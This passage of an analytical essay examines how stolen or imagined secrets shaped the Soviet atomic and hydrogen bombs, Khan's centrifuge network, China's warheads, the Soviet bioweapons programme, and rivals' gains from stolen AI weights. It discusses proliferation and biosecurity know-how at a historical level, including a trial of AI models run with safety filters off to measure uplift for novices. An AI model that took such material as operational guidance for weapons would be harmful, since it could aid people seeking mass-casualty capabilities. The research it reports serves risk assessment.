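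He also wanted the bomb quickly, which settled the choice of design. Khariton told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design, but chose to build first "a bomb we already knew would work". The device the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 followed the American plutonium design, though Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy.

### How much time the theft saved

Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project fall between six months and two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. He argued that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes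 declassified documents, also estimates a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. In his interview, Holloway said only that the Soviet Union could have gone ahead without the intelligence, but more slowly.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Dean gave his figure decades before anyone outside the Soviet Union could read its records, and later writers may partly be repeating him. People who had worked on the bomb also had reputations at stake. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information had made the bomb possible, the scientists published the secret record to defend themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but said they still had many questions to solve. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, also rejected the idea that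 spies rather than physicists had built the bomb.

Forecasts by people who didn't know about the spying provide a rough check on how much time it saved. In March 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe predicted that a determined country could match the American work in about five years, according to Time's *Striking Twelve*. The Soviet Union took a little over four years from Hiroshima, about a year less. In an October 1946 estimate quoted by the CIA, US intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, which would imply that spying saved anything from a few months to four years.

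But espionage alone doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts and the actual date, because the forecasters also made mistakes unrelated to it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, doubted the ability of Soviet engineers, but they did very well with what they had. Other forecasters underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* describes both errors, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

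Uranium supply is also the main reason to think that spying saved the Soviet Union less time. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor, and a reactor needs many tons of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough, although its specialists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Kurchatov thought this oxide saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

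The Soviet programme could not test its bomb until both the design and the plutonium were ready. Suppose the plutonium was going to be ready in mid-1949 whatever the designers did. Stealing a design then saved a year if Soviet physicists would have needed until mid-1950 to finish their own, but no time if they could have finished by the end of 1948. Beria had the American plan in October 1945, nearly four years before the test, so the design was evidently not what delayed the programme in the end. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947 but missed the date because of trouble with plutonium production.

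Spying still saved the Soviets some time despite the uranium argument, because the spies also sent information about plutonium and which methods worked. About a year seems a reasonable estimate, and two years is possible. Even one year might have mattered, because without it the first Soviet test would have come after the Korean War began in June 1950, and the American debate about what to build next might also have started later.

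### The hydrogen bomb and the confession

The next weapon was the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much more powerful reaction between light atoms. Truman decided to pursue it within days of Fuchs's confession. The order of events makes it doubtful that Fuchs's exposure contributed to the decision, although *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010), a page on the History channel's website, presents it and the Soviet test as joint causes.

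| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces that the test has taken place |
| 9 November 1949 | The Atomic Energy Commission writes to Truman about the hydrogen bomb |
| Late January 1950 | Fuchs confesses in Britain |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman directs the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb |
| Early February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
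| 10 March 1950 | Truman approves preparations for producing the bomb |
| May 1950 | The commission decides to build two reactors for it |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea attacks South Korea |

Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, wrote during the debate that he believed it had begun with a memorandum he sent his fellow commissioners after Truman announced the Soviet test (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, 1949). By the time Fuchs confessed, officials had been arguing for about four months. Codebreakers had already identified a report by Fuchs among wartime Soviet cables, and a few British and American investigators suspected him by the middle of 1949, according to The New York Review of Books. But they only had a suspicion about one man, while every official in the debate knew about the Soviet test.

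Truman's public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), referred to defence against any possible aggressor without naming a country. It did not mention Fuchs, but that proves little, because Truman would hardly have discussed an unfinished spy case. The order of events is better evidence, since the proposal, the arguments and the commission's advice all came before Fuchs confessed.

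The theft did contribute indirectly to the January decision. If it brought the Soviet test forward by a year, it also brought forward the shock that started the American debate, and it would have done so even if nobody had caught Fuchs.

Fuchs's confession had a clearer effect in the following weeks. He had attended a 1946 conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, so American officials now had to assume that Moscow knew their early ideas. In February 1950 Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who handled atomic affairs for the military, wrote a memorandum suggesting that, in the worst case, the Soviet Union might have started earlier and got further than anyone had supposed, and could already be producing hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, then pressed for an all-out programme, and on 10 March Truman approved preparations for production.

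Loper was wrong. In the summer of 1949 Beria had received a recommendation to go ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but he had set it aside to concentrate on the atomic test. He asked for draft orders only after Truman's announcement appeared in the American press, and Stalin signed them in late February 1950, Holloway found. So the Soviet Union was only starting its full programme when Loper was warning that it might be ahead. Discovering that a rival had stolen secrets led officials to imagine the worst about what it had done with them.

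It is harder to tell how much the confession influenced the March decision. The January directive had already committed the United States to the work, and a hydrogen bomb would need large quantities of tritium, a form of hydrogen that the commission could make only by giving up some plutonium production. In May the commission decided to build two new reactors to avoid that, according to a history in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. A decision like the one in March was likely once the research made progress. The confession probably brought it forward by months, and the Korean War would soon have created pressure for it anyway.

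Stolen information helped start Soviet hydrogen bomb research but contributed less to the weapons that came out of it. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow the early American design for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet leaders responded by setting up two study groups. Zeldovich's group saw the stolen design, but the group that included Andrei Sakharov did not. Sakharov came up with a different idea, and the Soviet Union tested his version first, in August 1953. The design Fuchs sent never became a working weapon in either country.

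Sakharov and Zeldovich later worked out a more powerful two-stage bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in November 1955. Shortly before the test, the heads of the project wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviets had not stolen it. He adds that they were still reacting to the United States, because American tests had shown that very large explosions were possible.

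The arms race then grew far more than a year's head start could explain. According to Holloway, the US arsenal had a total explosive power of about 70 megatons in 1953 and thousands of megatons four years later. For much of the 1950s, the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many weapons as the United States. It decided to match the American numbers only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, because its leaders believed the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals.

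### One theft, several countries

The designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan stole spread to more countries than Fuchs's secrets, which went to one government. Khan took the designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then sold them to at least three other countries.

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO worked for URENCO, a British, German and Dutch company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. Thousands of centrifuges in sequence can raise the share to the level needed for a power station or, with further enrichment, a bomb.

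The United States had pressed the Dutch authorities in the 1960s to keep centrifuge technology secret, partly because it feared that a foreigner might get the designs. The treaty that created URENCO required all three governments to agree before someone from another country could see certain details. Khan nevertheless got a job that involved documents classified up to secret, and concerns about him emerged only in 1975, according to Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021). He left for Pakistan that December with the designs and in 1976 founded the laboratory at Kahuta that built Pakistan's centrifuges.

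Pakistan already wanted a bomb because of its rivalry with India, and Khan's theft gave it a way to make the material for one. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974, while Khan was still working in the Netherlands. Pakistan tested its own weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after a new series of Indian tests.

Khan also needed parts, so he built a network of suppliers to buy them abroad. He later used the network to sell nuclear technology, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, an article from RUSI, a British defence institute. Treverton and Arms write in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme* that he offered Iran centrifuge designs in 1987. According to the Arms Control Association, he helped Iran from the late 1980s to at least the mid-1990s, and Libya from the early 1990s to possibly 2002. An expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*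 says Pakistan traded nuclear technology to North Korea for ballistic missile technology. Khan admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, but North Korea has denied buying it.

Centrifuges found in Iran and Libya provide some of the evidence. Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade (2005) relayed a report in the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* that they used Dutch technology from the 1970s. People had repeatedly copied the same designs over some thirty years, and URENCO had no way to get them back.

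The buyers got very different results. Libya bought components, complete centrifuges and a weapon design but never had a working weapons programme. In October 2003 officials seized thousands of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya, and Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards. North Korea used plutonium in its first nuclear test in 2006, so that bomb did not depend on Khan's centrifuges. Iran probably gained the most, since it based its first production centrifuge on a Pakistani model and went on to build thousands.

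Khan's case shows how far the effects of one theft can spread, but his customers also relied on machines, uranium gas and the help of suppliers who knew where to buy unusual parts. People still dispute how much the Pakistani government knew, so he may not have acted alone. Laufer (2005) warned in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of Khan's dealings was unknown, so he may have had other buyers.

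### The dispute over China

In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads. A month earlier, at the committee's urging, US intelligence agencies had published the main findings of their own damage assessment. The agencies also concluded that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but they were much more cautious about what it had gained.

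The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) concluded that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future nuclear weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs. But China had also learned from foreign scientists, conferences, the press, declassified American documents and its own research, and according to the statement, nobody could determine how much each source had contributed. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts did not know whether China had obtained secret documents or had picked up the information from careless conversations.

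The agencies also found no sign that the collection effort had changed the nuclear forces China had deployed by then. China had long been able to put several warheads on its large missiles but had not done so. Its interest in smaller warheads can be explained without theft. Since the 1980s it had worried that an enemy could destroy its missiles before it could fire them, and smaller warheads would let it use mobile missiles, which are harder to hit. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) noted that China had been trying to modernise its missiles for well over a decade.

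Two members of the Cox committee criticised its report, according to the Arms Control Association. John Spratt thought some of its statements would "not bear scrutiny", and Norman Dicks expected experts to challenge its worst-case conclusions. Both were Democrats on a committee with a Republican majority, and the Clinton administration had political reasons to play down the damage. But a panel of outside weapons and security experts had reviewed the agencies' assessment and agreed with it.

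The agencies' account of what had happened by 1999 is more convincing because it separates what China stole from what China built. But it does not show that the theft was harmless, since new warheads and missiles take many years to develop, and the agencies said that stolen information could help China put several warheads on a future mobile missile.

### Why a stolen design is not a working bomb

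Some scholars doubt that stolen designs help much. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), arguing that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, so a country that steals a design still has to develop the practical skills itself and partly reinvent the bomb. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, Stalin's full support and a description of the American bomb, yet took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to create it.

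Britain had an even better start, since some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, but it also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a noticeably different bomb. The historian Dennis gives an American example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The designers were also trying new materials and unusual designs, so lack of experience was only part of the problem.

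The Soviet comparison has a similar weakness. Building reactors and finding uranium in a country devastated by war would have taken years even if Soviet designers had known everything the Americans knew, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged the size of that effort. A copy that takes as long as the original may still be quicker than a design made from scratch under the same conditions. Their argument shows that theft does not remove most of the work, but not how long the work would have taken without theft.

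Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They produced a credible design within about three years. A thief would therefore gain less from a basic design than its secrecy suggests, because good physicists can work one out. But the three never had to make the plutonium or build the bomb, and those steps involve much of the tacit knowledge.

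In a 2014 article in *International Security*, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, argued from the history of national centrifuge programmes that small teams in several countries had built working centrifuges without stolen designs or much foreign help. If he is right, Pakistan may have been able to enrich uranium eventually without Khan's theft, and the theft may only have saved it time. The same would apply to Khan's customers, though a government with few engineers would presumably gain more from a tested design.

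Alexander Montgomery went further in "Stop Helping Me" (2013), arguing that outside help can slow a weapons programme. For example, a government may buy advanced equipment that its engineers can't run, and spend years on it instead of developing simpler technology and their skills. Libya fits this description. Dennis doubted that anyone there could have used the weapons equipment Khan promised, and noted that Libya often bought sophisticated arms that its forces could not operate. But weak programmes are the most likely to seek help, so a slow programme that received help might have been slow without it.

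Dennis also discussed Pakistan, which according to news reports received bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but is unlikely to stop it.

The need for hands-on skill may also slow newcomers less as a technology matures. Dennis gave the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first, many laboratories had a single technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and a laboratory can now buy one and train someone to use it.

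## What stolen and imagined biological secrets changed

Biologists publish most of what they learn about dangerous germs, whereas governments keep warhead designs secret. A biological weapons programme can therefore learn a great deal without spies, and there are fewer proven thefts of biological secrets than of nuclear ones. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and some of the people in it believed they were competing with an American programme that no longer existed.

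### Dangerous information and the choice to publish

Dangerous biological information includes data on germs and on weaknesses in defences, as well as ways to produce a germ in quantity and make a weapon from it. Governments also want to know what their rivals are working on, and this knowledge may persuade them that they need a weapon even if it doesn't help them build one.

Scientists publish many sequences and experiments because others need them to develop vaccines, track outbreaks and check results. But publication can also create what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A lethal pathogen's genetic sequence is an obvious example, but a general idea can be enough for someone who can work out the details. Even drawing attention to something already published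 can be hazardous, because an attacker has countless possible methods to search through and a warning may point to the best one. Trying to hide an idea can have the same effect if the attacker concludes that it must be valuable.

Publishing a secret in a journal makes it available to everyone, not just to the one buyer a thief usually supplies. In late 2011, two research teams were preparing to publish experiments in which they had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details, but changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared. One of the researchers had already described his results at a conference.

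*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that scientists can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. That favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a result is. But secrecy also keeps the result from people who could find mistakes or build defences, so some scientists prefer to give vetted researchers access to the data.

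### What the Soviet programme took from abroad

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928. Its army captured staff of Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria in 1945 and learned from them how large and advanced the Japanese programme had been. Soviet officials also read Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who had worked on biological weapons during the war and published an article and a book about them in the late 1940s. His book was partly about how to avoid biological warfare, but several former Soviet weapons scientists said his writings were the main reason their government expanded its programme in the 1950s (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

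In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet leadership had just approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which would use the new methods of genetic engineering. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

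Leitenberg found that nearly every line of research in the enlarged programme followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. He also criticised the US Defense Department for publishing technical details of its biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design from declassified documents. The US government moved to reclassify many such documents in 2001, but it could not recall reports that had circulated for more than 35 years.

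Bostrom writes that when a country develops new weapons, it also creates information that its enemies can obtain, so if it is far ahead of its rivals, it may sometimes be safer to slow down. The United States had given up its biological weapons by the early 1970s, but its earlier research was still helping the Soviet Union build its own.

### Belief in a hidden American programme

Soviet biology was weak in the 1960s because the government had banned standard genetics until 1964 in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money to catch up with the West and decided that promising weapons was the surest way to get it. He reportedly said that if scientists "offer one weapon", the Communist Party would give them full support, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. Ovchinnikov's ally Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge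 of the biological programme, had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

A rival American programme was a useful argument for both men, and Soviet officials had some reason to believe that one existed. Before 1969 the US programme had awarded 440 contracts to companies and 288 to educational institutions, so its work could plausibly have continued there after the army's laboratories closed. When Soviet officials toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. American military journals also printed speculative articles about future weapons. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Soviet readers may have assumed the same of American articles.

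The KGB, the Soviet security service, encouraged the belief that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012, interviewed former scientists from its secret laboratories. All of them had attended briefings at which KGB officers made this claim and said that the Soviet Union had to develop such weapons too. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials knew the American programme had ended but may not have told their subordinates.

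Ken Alibek, the best-known witness, was deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a biological weapons programme until he visited US sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He defected the following year. His account is good evidence of what a senior manager believed but much weaker evidence of why Soviet leaders made their decisions, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know. Other parts of his testimony are doubtful. He described plans to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead. Alibek later worked in the American biodefence business, which gave him a reason to stress the threat.

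### The American deception

US agencies had themselves told Moscow that the hidden programme existed. The FBI and the US Army had long used false information to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. In one operation, an army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for 21 years, starting in 1959. He passed on real and fake nerve-gas data to sidetrack the Soviet chemical programme, according to a Publishers Weekly review of David Wise's book *Cassidy's Run*. Wise told C-SPAN that the FBI controlled everything Cassidy handed over. But a deception like this also helps a rival, because the rival will believe the fake secrets only if enough of the others are true.

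After November 1969 the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says other US agencies knew nothing about it until early 1971. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the deception spurred Soviet work on biological weapons. By his account, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States, passed on some of the false information.

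| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The FBI and the US Army begin a deception about chemical and biological weapons research |
| August 1967 | Soviet leaders call for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the offensive biological programme; later messages to Moscow claim that it continues in secret |
| Mid-1971 | US officials stop the false messages |
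| By the end of 1971 | Soviet leaders approve the expansion of their own programme |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 1973 | The Soviet military sets up a new directorate to run the enlarged programme |

The messages reached Moscow shortly before the decision to expand, which supports Garthoff's account. He also found a reference to the 1967 decree in a Soviet archive index, though he could not obtain the decree. But the United States actually had a biological weapons programme in 1967, so accurate reports could have prompted that decree.

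Other evidence suggests that the deception had a smaller effect. Leitenberg reports that Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, although papers written 15 years after the decision might not mention it anyway. Zilinskas does not list the deception among his six factors behind the expansion, which include the scientists' lobbying, the military's habit of copying Western technology and the good chance of keeping the work secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two historians call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their joint book, but say only that it may have reinforced an existing belief. Russia still keeps the records of the decision closed, so a larger effect remains possible.

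The Soviet Union would probably have expanded its programme without the false messages, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting it and the KGB could exaggerate the American threat on its own. The messages may have persuaded a few doubters. The belief in a secret American programme probably mattered more, since it gave supporters of the Soviet programme an argument that nobody with a lower clearance could check. That belief outlasted the deception by 20 years. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, but anyone sure that it existed could take this failure as a sign that it was well hidden.

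So a false secret can help drive an arms race, at least on one side. The United States had no offensive programme to expand, and it knew too little about the Soviet one to respond. In October 1989, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow to close it rather than restarting their own. Leitenberg found that their leaders and diplomats raised the matter on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. The Cold War was ending, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a similar discovery in a tenser period might have had a different result.

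A false claim about biological weapons helped the US government make its public case for invading Iraq. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making such weapons. The main source for this claim was an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had lied. The US government also had other reasons for invading.

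### Hackers and vaccine research

The COVID-19 pandemic gave governments a strong reason to steal biological research. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused a hacking group known as APT29 of targeting vaccine developers and said it was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence. Russia denied involvement. Days later US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with hacking hundreds of targets over more than a decade, partly for China's Ministry of State Security. In the indictment, prosecutors said the men had looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments, but did not allege that they had stolen a vaccine.

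A later case involves a more definite allegation of theft. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors say he was working for a Chinese security bureau when he broke into a Texas university's network in early 2020 and copied the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man.

No public evidence shows that stolen data gave Russia or China a vaccine. Both countries had their own candidates early in the pandemic, and Russia's was based on a method its developers had already used against other diseases. Stolen vaccine research is also less threatening than a stolen weapon design, because vaccinating one country's people sooner does not make its rivals less safe.

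In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Mixing the altered emails with genuine ones may well have made them more believable.

### Insiders in Winnipeg and Fort Detrick

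In July 2019, officials escorted two scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and her husband Keding Cheng, out of Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. Both lost their jobs in January 2021. According to documents the government released in 2024, Canada's intelligence service concluded that Qiu had deliberately passed scientific knowledge and materials to China and lied about her ties to Chinese institutions. She denied wrongdoing when investigators interviewed her. Prosecutors had not charged either scientist by the time the documents came out.

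The case is hard to judge because Qiu's job included legitimate work with foreign scientists. In March 2019 the laboratory sent samples of Ebola and other viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Qiu had helped arrange the shipment, but the laboratory had approved it. The public record does not show that China used anything from Winnipeg for weapons. In Canada the main results were demands for better security and a long fight in Parliament over the documents.

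The most harmful insider case involved the anthrax letters of 2001. In September and October, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI linked the attacks to Bruce Ivins, a specialist at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory who died by suicide in 2008, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Vulnerable to Bio Warfare Attack*. Prosecutors had been preparing to charge him, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

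In 2011 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence. It found that the spores in the letters were genetically consistent with a flask in Ivins's care, but that the science alone could not prove where they had come from. The FBI had also relied on other evidence, such as the hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night, but no court ever tested that evidence.

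If the FBI was right, Ivins did not need to steal any information, because he already had the germs, the equipment and decades of practice. Some officials and journalists at first suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda. The government responded to the attacks by raising annual spending on civilian biodefence from several hundred million dollars to several billion. The money paid for vaccines and better detection, but also for more laboratories, so more people learned to handle dangerous germs. Secret defensive work can also look like a weapons programme to a foreign government, which can start a security dilemma.

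### Why stolen data is seldom enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, examined several state bioweapons programmes and the cult Aum Shinrikyo in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that their success depended heavily on tacit knowledge and on whether managers let people share it. Germs are living things and respond to small differences in handling that written instructions rarely cover.

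Her evidence includes the Soviet Union's attempt to reproduce its own anthrax weapon at another plant. After an accident at a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 released anthrax spores over the city, the government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new team had written instructions and, unlike a foreign thief with the same documents, help from experienced specialists. By her account, the team still took about five years to get the weapon into production.

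The rest of the Soviet record supports the same conclusion. Leitenberg reports that after almost 20 years of work on genetic engineering, the country's stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. He also found that the programme's secrets apparently did not spread to other countries after the Soviet Union collapsed. Only a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries suspected of wanting such weapons, and none of them had worked in the programme. No network is known to have sold biological weapons secrets the way A. Q. Khan's sold nuclear ones.

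But the programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied used older technology, and some suffered from fear, rivalry and bad management as well as a lack of skill. A better-run programme might get more use out of the same stolen data. Machines also now do some of the skilled work, such as copying DNA. And a state with good biologists may need only the one result it is missing.

### Whether AI can replace the missing skill

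AI models can answer questions at any hour, which might make up for the lack of an experienced colleague. The leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix failed experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

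Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

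Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it cannot rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

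AI users did better on some partial measures. Of the AI users, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

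The cell-growing result also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. Biologists traditionally learn that skill from a mentor, but more than half the beginners managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Assembling DNA was much harder. The models often suggested wrong sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors.

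The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the participants never had to combine the steps into one project. But it may understate what AI can do now, because the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and the models have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

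None of the trial's participants had stolen data, but the results suggest how much it might have helped. AI was most useful for getting started and finding a procedure. Stolen instructions would provide some of the same help, but neither they nor AI can give a beginner practice. Trained biologists can make better use of both because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. AI may therefore increase a state's gains from theft more than an amateur's, though the trial included no experts.

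## What a stolen or copied AI model gives a rival

AI models go out of date much faster than bombs, so a rival that steals one has less time to benefit. How much the rival gains, and for how long, depends on whether it steals the model's weights, steals the insights used to build the model, or trains its own model on the original's answers.

| What the rival takes | What it gains at once | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts |
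|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model to run and adapt | Chips to serve many users, and the means to build the next model | Until it would have had an equally good model anyway |
| An algorithmic insight | Nothing until it trains or changes a model | Chips, data and engineers | Weeks to years, until it would have found the method itself or a better one replaces it |
| Distilled answers | Examples for training its own model | Chips, a model to train, and the abilities that the answers do not convey | Until a better model comes out and it has to collect new answers |

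### Weights and insights

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips may be enough for light use. By contrast, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek wanted 200,000 chips to train a frontier model. An intelligence agency using a model to search for software flaws could manage with a modest data centre, but a company with millions of customers would need far more computing power.

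A rival that steals a model's weights does not get the training data, the results of failed experiments or the people who know why one setting worked and another did not. Good engineers could learn some of the techniques behind the model from its weights, but the rival would still have to train the next model on its own.

A stolen insight can keep its value from one model to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its inventors published it could have made all its later language models much more useful. The files Linwei Ding took from Google were also closer to insights than to weights.

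Insights can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with roughly a tenth of the computing power used for leading American models, yet they competed with those models on several benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). But outside analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million that the company gave as the cost of training V3 covered only the final run. Some insights take much less computing power to use, because developers can apply them to a model that somebody else has already trained.

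How long an insight stays valuable depends partly on whether outsiders can see it at work. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Anyone who tried o1 could tell that long reasoning produced better answers, so rivals knew what to aim for without stealing anything. A subtle change to the training process may not be visible to outsiders, so the company that made it could keep it secret for years.

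### How much of a lead each theft removes

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leading company, and both improve their models at the same steady pace. On 1 January the rival steals the leader's newest weights and catches up. If it can only run the stolen model, it is a month behind again by 1 February and four months behind by 1 May. By then its own engineers have built a model as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer helps. Averaged over the year, the rival is about 3.3 months behind instead of four.

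The rival keeps its gain for longer if it can improve the stolen model. If it improves the model half as fast as the leader improves its own, it falls behind by half a month every month and loses its four-month gain in eight months. If it matches the leader's pace, it stays level. A company only four months behind probably has engineers who can do some of this work. It could also use the stolen model to write training examples for its next model, and the owner could not cut off access.

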